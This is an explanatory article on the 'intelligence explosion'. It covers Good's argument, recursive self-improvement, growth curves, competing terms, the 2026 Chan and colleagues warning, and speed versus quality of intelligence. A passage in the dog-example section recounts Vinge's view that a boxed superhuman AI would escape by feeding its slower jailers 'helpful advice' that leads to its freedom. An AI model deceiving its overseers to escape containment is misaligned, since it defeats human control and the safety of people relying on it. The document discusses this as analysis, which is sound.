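# Intelligence explosion: what the term means and whether machine intelligence could keep accelerating

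## The idea of an intelligence explosion and the growth terms needed to discuss it

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence driven by machines that improve machines. If an artificial intelligence (AI) system can design AI systems, it can help build a better one, which can help build one better still, and progress might then be faster than any human research team could achieve. The phrase comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking and early computers. Writers since Good have disagreed about how fast and how far intelligence would have to rise to deserve the name, and about whether such a rise could happen at all. The question of whether it could happen has become more practical now that AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones.

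### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a few lines for the argument. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
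4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 follows almost directly from the definition. A machine that beats every person at every intellectual activity also beats human engineers at designing machines. Since human engineers designed this machine, it should be able to design a better one, if a better one is possible. The definition is stricter than this argument requires. A machine that was superb at designing machines but bad at poetry would not count as ultraintelligent, yet it could start the same process.

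Good (1959) had earlier given a rougher version of the argument in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM. The lecture describes a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that is capable enough to work on its own successor, after which an "explosion" would clearly occur. Good also guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near a "critical size", so the world would pass quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. By 1965 Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. No one did. That counts against Good's timing but doesn't affect the argument, which only applies once such a machine exists.

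The argument's weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4. An explosion requires the second machine to design a third, the third a fourth, and so on. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this repetition implicit in Good's reasoning (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Good does say in his introduction that ultraintelligent machines will design all later machines, but he gives no reason there to think that the improvements will stay large or keep coming quickly.

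Both things matter, as some simple arithmetic shows. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine scores 100 on an ability scale and designs a successor that scores 110. If every later gain is half the size of the one before, the scores go 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, without ever reaching 120. Each machine designs a better one, as described in step 3, but there is no explosion. Suppose instead that every gain is a full 10 points, but each new machine takes twice as long to make as the one before, starting with one year for the first successor. Ten rounds of improvement would then take 1,023 years.

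So the argument needs an extra premise, roughly that each improvement is large enough, and arrives soon enough, to bring about the next. Good thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, doubling the cost would buy ultraintelligence. But this estimate covers only the step up from human level, not the steps after it. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats the missing premise as the real open question and discusses it in terms of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra intelligence a system gets by using its intelligence to improve itself. It also quotes a version of the premise that the philosopher David Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that, within some class of systems, a given increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of what that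 designer can make.

Yudkowsky illustrates the two requirements with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. In a reactor, each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. Fermi's reactor produced an average of 1.0006 new neutrons for every old one, just above the break-even value of 1, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the prompt neutrons, those released without delay, had reached 1.0006 on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, which would have been disastrous even though the return per round was the same. Yudkowsky explicitly offers the reactor as a simple case to think with, not as evidence about AI. This seems right, because uranium atoms do not get harder to split the way research problems can get harder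 to solve.

### The loop in present-day terms

This process is usually called recursive self-improvement. AI helps make better AI, which then contributes more. The word "self" is used loosely, because a system might alter its own software or help build an entirely new system. Good already had both in mind. In reply to a science-fiction story about a machine that refuses to design its replacement for fear of losing its job, he remarked that the machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

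*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, divides AI research and development into the work of research scientists, who come up with hypotheses, design experiments and interpret the results, and that of research engineers, who write the code, keep the experiments running and fix what breaks. One cycle might start with an idea for a better way to train a model. Someone codes it and tests it on a small model. If the result looks good, the change goes into the training of the next large model, which then helps with the ideas, code and experiments for the model after it.

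AI systems have taken over these tasks unevenly. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by May 2026 the company's model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code its staff were adding to their shared codebase. Claude could also match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remained in choosing which goals to pursue. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its target of an "automated research intern". Fortune (2026) reports that the company defined this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's next target, for March 2028, is a system that sets its own research questions. People at OpenAI still set priorities and assess results, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

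Whether this already counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, which no one has yet achieved. Ord uses it much more broadly, for anything from humans doing nearly all the work to AI doing all of it, and whether the gains fade or explode. The broader definition is more useful for asking whether AI progress could speed up further progress, because AI might accelerate research considerably while people still choose the directions, and a fully automated laboratory might still run out of good ideas.

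The generation time is how long one trip round the loop takes, and it depends on what the AI is improving. Ord gives a range from decades for a new chipmaking technology, through months for a better way of training a large model, down to seconds for changes to the software around a finished model. The quickest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good, so on their own they would probably soon run out of things to improve.

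### Compute, efficiency and returns

Arguments over whether the loop can sustain itself lean on a few terms from computing and economics. A bakery will do to explain them.

Compute is the computing power that a developer uses to train AI systems, run them and test research ideas. The same hardware can do all three, but time spent on one is unavailable for the others.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given AI capability. It doubles when the compute needed for that capability halves. Toner and colleagues report that some AI companies have begun to track it by measuring how much compute it takes to reach a fixed training loss, a score for how badly a model predicts its training data.

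Efficiency is especially important to the feedback loop because AI researchers, unlike human ones, run on compute. If a company makes its AI twice as efficient, it can run twice as many copies on the same chips. This doubles the research labour it can put into making the AI more efficient still, even though each copy is no cleverer than before.

Elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent. If a bakery hires 1 percent more bakers, keeps the same ovens and bakes 0.5 percent more loaves, the elasticity of loaves with respect to bakers is 0.5. If the elasticity stayed at 0.5 over a larger range, doubling the number of bakers would raise output by only about 41 percent.

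That is a case of diminishing returns, where each further unit of an input adds less than the one before. In the bakery, this happens because the bakers get in each other's way and queue for the ovens. For research, Ord takes two reasons from a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. People who work on a problem at the same time duplicate some of each other's effort, which economists call "stepping on toes". The easy ideas also tend to be found first, leaving harder ones, which they call "fishing out". Much of the dispute about an intelligence explosion is over whether the extra research labour from better AI would outweigh these diminishing returns.

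### Four shapes of growth

"Exponential" has a narrower meaning than "fast", though people often use it that way, and the difference matters here. The table shows four invented quantities that all start at 1.

| Shape of growth | Rule | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | add 1 each year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Exponential | double each year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
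| Super-exponential, no end date | double, then triple, then quadruple, and so on | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 |
| Singular | divide 5 by the years left until year 5 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 5 | no finite value |

Linear growth adds the same amount each year, so its percentage rate falls. Exponential growth keeps the same percentage rate, here 100 percent a year. Growth is super-exponential when the percentage rate keeps rising, as in the last two rows. The quantity that doubles, then triples, then quadruples can keep growing for ever, but it is finite on every date, however large it gets. The singular quantity passes every finite level before year 5. It reaches 50 about five weeks before that point and 500 less than four days before it.

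The singular row is also the lowest in the table for most of the period, and has only just drawn level with the linear row at year 4. A short stretch of data can therefore mislead in either direction, since a curve that will reach infinity by a fixed date may grow slowly at first, and one that grows startlingly fast may never reach it. Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If this pattern continued, growth would be super-exponential but the measure would still be finite on every future date, though some readers would take the pattern as a sign of a coming singularity.

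Ord retells an example, published by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985, of how growth could reach infinity by a fixed date. Suppose that AI systems do all the research needed to double the speed of computers, and that they run on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and infinitely many doublings fit within four years. This requires the time per doubling to shrink towards zero. If each round of improvement must take at least some minimum time, only a finite number can happen before any given date, and if each adds a finite amount, there can be no singularity.

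### Three claims to keep apart

"There will be an intelligence explosion" can mean that AI progress gets faster, that it keeps getting faster by itself, or that it runs to infinity. Each claim needs quite different evidence.

Faster progress is the most modest of these claims, and estimates of it already exist. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports one by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that Anthropic's scores on standard tests improved as much in the past year as they would previously have improved in two. It attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance, with what it called substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned the study and redacted the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot fully check the figure. Even if it is right, progress may continue at double the old pace without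 accelerating further. Progress could still be alarming in that case. Ord notes that a one-time tenfold speedup in AI research would deliver a decade of human-only progress every year without changing the underlying shape of the curve.

Self-sustaining acceleration is a stricter condition, in which the percentage rate of progress keeps rising with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and chips. The condition on inputs matters because adding inputs can produce growth on its own. A bakery that buys more ovens every year will sell more bread every year, and we can't tell from its sales alone how much of the growth came from better recipes. AI companies have likewise been adding chips and staff while their models improved. The strictest version of the claim is a software intelligence explosion, in which better AI software alone keeps progress accelerating while the stock of chips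 stays fixed.

Hardly anyone claims that growth would become infinite in the real world. Ord is "not sure whether anyone working in this field believes this will actually happen". Researchers who use singular curves typically expect them to fit for a while and then fail, perhaps because intelligence or efficiency reaches a ceiling or because the generation time cannot shrink any further. The absurdity of infinite intelligence refutes only the claim of infinite growth, though critics sometimes treat it as refuting the whole idea of an intelligence explosion. AI progress could drive its own acceleration for some time and then level off, either a little above the starting point or many orders of magnitude above it.

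## How writers have used the term, and what the comparison with an explosion implies

### From Turing's atomic pile to Good's "explosion"

The comparison between thinking and a nuclear chain reaction is older than the phrase "intelligence explosion". Turing (1950) used it when answering an objection he credited to Ada Lovelace, that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. On that view, an idea put into a machine produces a brief response that dies away, like the sound of a struck piano string. Turing also compared the machine to an atomic pile, the early name for a nuclear reactor. In a small pile, a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that fades, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A few are supercritical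 and turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical too.

Turing's comparison doesn't yet describe an intelligence explosion, because what multiplies in it is ideas inside one mind, and the mind doesn't get any better at having them. Turing didn't offer the comparison as evidence, and called it one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

Good's 1959 lecture applied similar language to machines that design machines. It is reasonable to guess that Good took the lecture's "critical size" from Turing's pile, since the ideas are similar and the two men had worked together, but the lecture doesn't list Turing's paper among its references. Good put "explosion" in quotation marks in both 1959 and 1965, as one does with a figure of speech, and neither text gives a growth rate or an end point. In the lecture, Good favoured simulating intelligence on ordinary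 computers partly because this would lengthen the transition to very good machines and give people a chance to adapt.

In 1965 Good found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction had made the point. As an example of someone who had missed it, he cited B. V. Bowden, who argued on British television in 1962 that there was no reason to build a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by having children. Academics went on ignoring the idea for decades. Chalmers (2010) writes in *The Singularity* that most of the later discussion took place in internet forums, popular books and workshops outside universities. This may help explain why it produced so many competing terms.

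### Singularity, foom and takeoff

The most successful rival term was "singularity". In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would soon create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. Vinge, a science fiction writer, thought Good had understood the runaway process but had missed its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. In Vinge's use, a singularity is also partly a limit on what people can foresee, and he reported that science fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future".

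"Singularity" had other meanings. Mathematicians use it for a point where a quantity becomes infinite. In a 1958 recollection that Chalmers quotes, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam described talking with John von Neumann about technology that seemed to be accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Yudkowsky tried to clear up the confusion in 2007 and, by Chalmers's account, sorted the ideas into three schools: "accelerating change", whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil; "event horizon", which follows Vinge; and "intelligence explosion", which goes back to Good. A person can accept one without the others, because technology could keep accelerating while people did all the inventing, and a smarter-than-human machine could make the future unpredictable without ever building a successor.

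Chalmers instead distinguished three senses of "singularity". The loose sense covers ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence both go to infinity. The sense he calls core is Good's mechanism, in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one, even if the machines don't get faster and nothing becomes infinite.

To illustrate the strict sense, Chalmers takes Solomonoff's series of ever-faster computers and makes each new machine 10 percent more intelligent than the last as well. He accepts that an endless series is physically impossible but still finds the name "singularity" tolerable, because the process might push speed and intelligence to their physical limits, which human brains are probably far from reaching. Kurzweil, whose books did much to popularize the word, also doubted the infinite version. According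 to Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Kurzweil preferred a growth curve that is faster than exponential but finite at every date, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

"Foom" is a more playful word that imitates the sound of something igniting. It usually refers to one AI system improving itself so abruptly that it leaves every rival behind. The collected debate by the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues includes Hanson's chapter "AI Go Foom" and Yudkowsky's "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion". Hanson also wrote "Emulations Go Foom", about software copies of human brains, so the word has not been limited to programs that rewrite themselves.

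"Takeoff" describes the period in which AI rises from roughly human ability to far above it. A hard takeoff is very quick and a soft one is slower, though both may reach the same level of ability. The word has an advantage over "explosion" because in ordinary English a takeoff can be slow.

### Progress per year, or growth to infinity

Recent writers have mostly defined an intelligence explosion by the speed of progress. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, describes a decade of algorithmic progress happening in a year or less. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the term if the loop of AI improving AI makes progress "very fast", without giving a figure.

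Forethought, a research organisation, distinguishes three types of intelligence explosion by what AI has to improve: software alone, software and chip technology, or both plus chip production. In one of its scenarios, the third type begins at about the pace of progress from 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only later, which is a much slower start than the word "explosion" suggests.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe an explosion in scientific, technological and intellectual development, with decades of progress happening in years or months. They argue that AI able to stand in for human researchers could bring a century of technological progress in a decade, even without the loop of self-improvement that defined an intelligence explosion for Good.

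Two papers from 2026 use the term in opposite ways. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reserve it for singular growth, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. They complain that people conflate the term with recursive self-improvement and with full automation of AI research, and they build their analysis around self-sustaining acceleration instead.

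Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the term for a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI advances into months or less. Their definition does not involve infinite growth, and they add in a footnote that returns to research must eventually fall too low to sustain acceleration, because AI progress will reach computational and physical limits.

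### The warning by Chan and colleagues

The paper by Chan and colleagues received much of its attention because of who its 22 authors are. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The philosopher Hilary Greaves and the economist Anton Korinek are also among them.

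They write that AI systems are on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and that preliminary evidence suggests this automation, if it happens, could set off an explosion through software alone. They concentrate on software because AI is improving quickly at software work, and because developers can use a better AI system for research almost immediately, whereas factories need time to produce better chips.

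One part of the argument is the size of the AI workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day would equal the work of 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's systems, and it doesn't show that so many researchers could all do useful work at once.

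The other part is whether the loop could overcome the obstacles to research. Chan and colleagues discuss diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that AI can't yet do, and steps that take a long time, such as training a large model. They find the evidence mixed. In an illustrative calculation that uses past returns to research and assumes no other bottleneck, AI progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They ask governments to find out what is happening inside the companies, develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion, and prepare society for one.

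GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published the paper on 28 September 2026, and the news site Axios covered it the same day. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, stressed how senior the authors were and how little time governments would have to respond. Olson wrote that, according to the authors, AI able to automate its own improvement "will create" an explosion. The paper says "could", and Olson reports later in the article that the authors consider the outcome far from certain. The signatures are good evidence that people at the top of AI companies take the possibility seriously, but they are not evidence for the estimates behind the argument, which the authors call preliminary.

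### One fast year under each definition

An example shows how much the definitions differ. Suppose AI takes over enough of the work that AI research runs ten times faster for a year, producing ten years' worth of progress. Research gets no faster during that year, and afterwards it slows down.

| Writer and term | What has to happen | Does the fast year qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Good, "intelligence explosion" | Machines design better machines and leave human intelligence far behind | Only if it takes machines that far |
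| Vinge, "singularity" | Technology creates greater-than-human intelligence | Only if it does so that year |
| Chalmers, loose sense of "singularity" | Technological change gets ever faster, with unpredictable consequences | No, the pace rises only once |
| Chalmers, core sense | Each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one | Only if the gains come about this way |
| Chalmers, strict sense | Speed and intelligence go to infinity | No |
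| Situational Awareness, "intelligence explosion" | A decade of algorithmic progress takes a year or less | Yes, exactly |
| Forethought, "intelligence explosion" | AI improving AI makes progress very fast | Yes, if ten times is "very fast" |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, "intelligence explosion" | Decades of science and technology take years or months | Not unless other fields speed up too |
| Cunningham and colleagues, "intelligence explosion" | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time | No |
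| Chan and colleagues, "intelligence explosion" | Years of AI advances take months or less | Yes by the main text, no by a footnote |

The last row meets the main definition because, at ten times the normal speed, three years of progress take less than four months. But in a footnote, Chan and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration "necessary" for a software-driven explosion in their sense, citing Cunningham and colleagues' definition of such acceleration. The last row doesn't meet that condition, because AI gets much better during the fast year but research gets no faster. They admit in another footnote that an intelligence explosion is tricky to define precisely.

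One way to reconcile the two is to look at how research reached ten times its old speed. Ord sketches a possible explosion in which AI-driven research first speeds up, then runs at a steady, much faster rate, and finally levels off. The fast year could be the steady phase. If AI improvements alone had caused the speedup over the previous months, with no extra chips or staff, then there was a period of self-sustaining acceleration that had ended by the time the year began. If the company had instead bought ten times as many chips, there may not have been any self-sustaining acceleration.

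The year could still be harmful despite the "no" answers. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements double the efficiency of AI training every four and a half months. At ten times that pace, efficiency would double about every two weeks, or nearly 27 times in the year, for a total gain of roughly 100 million times. Nobody can confidently predict how that would change an AI system's abilities, but whether growth had stayed exponential would matter little to a government that had to cope with the result.

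### What a chain reaction has that AI lacks

For this comparison, four things are enough to describe a nuclear chain reaction: its multiplication factor (the number of new neutrons per old one, which was 1.0006 in Fermi's reactor), its generation time, its fuel (the stock of atoms that can split), and whatever ends it.

If the factor is 2 and each round takes a hundred-millionth of a second, which is roughly right for a bomb, then 80 doublings take less than a millionth of a second. Starting from one split atom, they bring the number of atoms splitting per round to about a million billion billion.

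That growth is only exponential. With a steady factor and a steady generation time, the reaction has a fixed doubling time, and it looks sudden because that time is so short. Self-sustaining acceleration also requires the percentage rate of growth to keep rising. A process could therefore be as explosive as a bomb and still fail Cunningham and colleagues' test for self-sustaining acceleration. It would then also fail their stricter definition of an intelligence explosion, which is further from a physical explosion than any other in the table except Chalmers's strict sense.

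The multiplication factor has a fairly close counterpart when better software lets a company run more copies of the same AI, because one can count the copies before and after each round, as one counts neutrons. Ord points out that many recent models describe this kind of growth, and that "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion" would be a more accurate name for it. The comparison fails when AI becomes more capable instead of more numerous. A chain reaction increases the number of neutrons without improving them, and there is no agreed unit for measuring whether one AI system is 1.2 times as capable as the system that designed it.

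The concept of generation time, which Ord borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear reactions, applies more easily to AI. Forethought puts the delay at about three months for training a new leading model, many months for getting new chip technology into use, and years for building chip factories. AI might shorten its own training runs, whereas neutrons in a nuclear reaction can't speed themselves up. Ord thinks generation time matters enough that governments might require the leading companies to report theirs.

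The comparison with an explosion is weakest on fuel. Research needs chips but doesn't use them up. It does use up electricity, but the supply continues. The nearest thing to fuel is probably the stock of undiscovered improvements, because each can be discovered only once. Unlike a physicist weighing uranium, nobody can measure how much of that stock there is. Forethought guesses, with large uncertainty, that software efficiency could improve by about 12 factors of ten before it approached physical limits. At the pace that Chan and colleagues use, the fast year described above would use eight of them. If both numbers were right, about four would remain, which is too few for a second such year.

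Physical explosions end quickly, too. Dynamite uses up nearly all its fuel. A nuclear bomb blows its own core apart, so neutrons escape instead of hitting more atoms, and the reaction stops with much of the fuel unspent. Turing's pile also ended by destroying itself. The comparison therefore supports the idea of sudden growth but not of unlimited growth, and it allows for an explosion that stops early. Ord similarly warns against assuming that an intelligence explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence, since it might reach the limits of a particular kind of chip or training method much sooner.

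After a bomb goes off, its energy disperses, whereas AI keeps the abilities it has gained when progress slows. Only the speed of progress rises and falls like an explosion. A microphone held too close to its loudspeaker may be a better comparison. The howl builds up quickly, stops getting louder when the amplifier reaches its limit, and then stays at full volume until someone turns it off. Ord uses the same example to show that feedback comes in steps, because the sound needs time to travel back to the microphone.

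People might also stop AI research, or never let it get that far. A reactor has control rods, which absorb neutrons and keep the multiplication factor down. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider options for pausing particular AI research workloads in data centres, which would be roughly equivalent to using control rods. Chalmers allows for this in his argument with what he calls "defeaters", which include deliberate prevention and a lack of interest in building the next machine, although the latter has no counterpart in a nuclear reaction.

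### Who would change the word

None of these writers wants to abolish the phrase. The disagreement is over how much it should cover.

Cunningham and colleagues object that "explosion" is used loosely to mean that AI has taken over AI research, that progress is accelerating, or that progress is heading for infinity, so people may establish the first and believe they have shown the others. In their models, progress can slow even after full automation if ideas get harder to find or an essential input runs short. Keeping "explosion" for the infinite case and using "self-sustaining acceleration" for the case people take seriously removes the ambiguity. But "explosion" then describes something hardly anyone expects, and Good's use of the term did not require anything so extreme.

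Ord objects to the word "intelligence" but accepts "explosion", which he uses in his title. A model in which a fixed level of ability takes less computing power to run does not directly describe rising intelligence, and he considers the lack of a model that does an important gap. He treats the efficiency models as a lower limit on what might happen, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

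A more basic doubt is whether anything explosive has begun. Toner and colleagues describe observers who see AI research tools as a mundane advance, like the move from machine code to modern programming languages or from paper to digital spreadsheets. Chan and colleagues partly agree. They note that better chips have long helped engineers design better chips, and that the difference now is how much of the work AI may come to do. Whether that difference justifies the word "explosion" depends on how large its effect is, which the comparison with spreadsheets doesn't show.

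Chan and colleagues mostly leave their case for keeping the broad sense implicit in how they use it. They are writing for policymakers, who care whether ten years' worth of change arrives in one year, whatever the shape of the curve. This is close to both Good's worry in 1959 about a very short transition and the ordinary meaning of "explosion". The broad sense seems the better definition for policy purposes.

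The definition is hard to apply in practice. "Years of progress" means progress that would otherwise have taken years, so using the definition requires estimating how fast AI would have advanced without AI's help. That estimate gets harder to make each year, as fewer researchers work without AI. A gradual speedup adds to the difficulty. If research became 60 percent faster every year, it would be more than ten times as fast after five years, yet no single year would look like an explosion to someone who compared it only with the year before.

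## Speed, quality and breadth: three ways intelligence can grow

A company could make its AI research ten times faster without making any of its AI systems cleverer. It might run the same systems on faster chips, or run more of them at once. Writers disagree about whether that would count as growth in intelligence. The disagreement matters in practice because each kind of gain affects the next round of AI research differently.

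### Three kinds of gain, and where copies fit

A speed gain means doing the same thinking in less time. A quality gain means doing thinking that was previously out of reach at any speed, and a breadth gain means doing well at more kinds of task. For a chess player, finding the usual moves in half the time is a speed gain. Finding a combination they would once have missed even with a month to think is a quality gain, and learning bridge is a breadth gain.

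The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a slightly different list in *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes forms that a mind far above the human level could take. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, summarizes them. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it improves when it gains members or organizes them better. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans can't manage in practice. The words "in practice" make Bostrom's kind of quality easier to reach than the kind defined above. Humans can't in practice do a task that would take a person a million years, but a fast enough copy of that person could.

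Bostrom's simplest example of speed is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation detailed enough to behave as a particular brain would. In a passage quoted by Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. If a friend drops a teacup, the emulation can watch it sink towards the carpet for several hours. (That is a little generous. A cup dropped from a height of one metre lands in just under half a second, which would feel like about an hour and a quarter.)

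At such speeds, the outside world becomes the bottleneck. An emulation that had to wait three months for a training run, roughly Forethought's figure for a new leading model, would experience the wait as 2,500 years. It would also receive very little new information for each year of thought. Sandberg (2018) warns that fast decisions may be no better than slow ones, because they may rest on little data.

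Many copies of one AI system would make up a collective in Bostrom's sense, though no copy would think faster, better or about more subjects than before. The reading group's guide compares improving a mind with becoming a better baker, who might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better cakes. Adding copies corresponds to baking more cakes. Copies can replace speed when the work splits into independent parts, but are a poor replacement otherwise. In the guide's example, a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one.

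It is harder to say whether enough ordinary minds add up to an extraordinary one. A reader of the guide argued that they don't, because ancient Athens probably had only a few hundred intellectuals and produced Aristotle, whereas the world now has perhaps a thousand times as many composers as in Mozart's day and has not produced a thousand Mozarts. Other readers replied that the first people in a field had the easiest discoveries to make, and that people cite Athens only because Aristotle lived there. The second reply seems decisive against Athens as evidence, since anyone who picks places by their geniuses will find some small places with geniuses, but it doesn't show that larger numbers of people do produce genius.

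Breadth isn't a separate form on Bostrom's list because the general definition already includes it. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) gave an earlier version of that definition, which required an intellect to be much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. It excluded companies and the scientific community, on the grounds that they aren't intellects and do badly at many things a single person can do.

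### A speed explosion, seen from inside and outside

Chalmers calls the process in Solomonoff's example of ever-faster computers a "speed explosion", and says it is logically independent of an intelligence explosion. Machines could keep getting faster without having any idea that a human engineer couldn't have had, or they could become more intelligent with each generation and still take two years to build each successor. In a footnote, Chalmers adds a "population explosion", a rapidly growing number of AI researchers, which Solomonoff had also discussed.

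This separation assumes, as Chalmers states openly, that a gain in speed alone isn't a gain in intelligence. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, points out that people usually measure intelligence with timed tests, so a faster mind would get a higher IQ. Wilks (2019), criticizing Bostrom, finds it hard to connect speed itself with any advance in a program's intelligence. He argues that recognizing a pattern depends on finding the right item in memory efficiently, and that engineers can always add raw speed by running processors in parallel. Yampolskiy's point seems to be mainly about the tests. If everyone had unlimited time, fast test-takers would lose most of their advantage, but people who can solve the hardest question would still do better than those who can't.

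In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a response to Chalmers, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter asked who would notice a speed explosion. If a society of simulated people and their simulated surroundings all ran on the same computers, doubling the computers' speed would make the people think twice as fast, but it would also double the speed of their clocks, conversations and sunsets. They would have no more time to think in each simulated day than before, and would notice the change only if they looked at the outside world, which would seem to have slowed to half its former pace.

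People outside would see something very different. *Hutter on Singularity*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog, describes an "inward explosion" that Hutter imagines, in which a fixed amount of matter turns into ever more efficient computers. The society inside would soon move too fast for outsiders to comprehend it or hold an intelligent conversation with it.

In a pure speed explosion, a problem that needs a century of thought still needs that much thought, but machines get through it in far less calendar time. People might receive a century's worth of research by the end of the week.

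The inhabitants fail to notice the speedup only if everything they deal with speeds up together, and AI research only partly meets this condition. Faster chips would speed up both the AI researchers and the experiments they run on those chips. But if better software let the researchers think faster on the same chips, their experiments might take as long as before and so seem much slower to them. Power stations and chip factories would not speed up in either case.

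### The dog that thinks fast

The usual argument against treating speed as a route to higher intelligence is that a dog's mind would not gain human insight just by running very fast. Vinge used this argument in the 1993 essay on the singularity, asking, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" The example was meant to distinguish "weak superhumanity", human-level thought at high speed, from "strong superhumanity", which is something more.

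Vinge still thought speed was useful. His dog example comes from an argument about whether people could keep a superhuman machine locked up, and he thought even the weak kind would get out. A prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly has years to come up with "helpful advice" that happens to lead to freedom. Vinge also allowed that a dog's mind might achieve something different if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up.

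In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Walsh (2016) used the dog example to dispute the argument that a singularity will come because silicon is faster than brain tissue and has kept getting faster. A faster-thinking dog, Walsh argued, is still unlikely to play chess. Human intelligence depends on many other things, including years of experience and training, and it isn't clear that a higher clock speed could replace them. Walsh accepted that AI would probably become superhuman within a few decades, and objected only to the idea of runaway growth.

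Yampolskiy replies that nobody has done the experiment. He notes that people have taught animals some sign language and simple arithmetic, and suggests that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play a decent game of chess. He answers the objection that dogs lack the necessary brain structures by citing people who live nearly normal lives with much of their brain missing, which suggests that brain tissue is more flexible than it looks. He concludes that the argument remains speculation until someone can test an accurate simulation of a dog. This is a fair point about evidence, but it doesn't make a chess-playing dog likely. His other example is an old Intel 286 processor that was too slow to recognize live speech. A faster processor solves that problem only if the right program already exists or can be written.

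Chess is also an odd example for this argument, because chess computers overtook people largely by examining more positions per second. Greater speed helped because the programs could already use extra time to find better moves, which a dog can't do. Whether speed helps a mind depends on what it would do with the extra time.

For that reason, the dog example is weak evidence about a machine that starts at the human level. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that the possibility of brain emulation undermines Walsh's argument, because a sped-up emulation would be a sped-up person. People can use extra time to develop new abilities. Over a few thousand years, with much the same brains, they went from counting on their fingers to quantum theory. Dogs made no comparable progress in that time. Perhaps there is a threshold between the two species beyond which extra time is enough for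 such progress.

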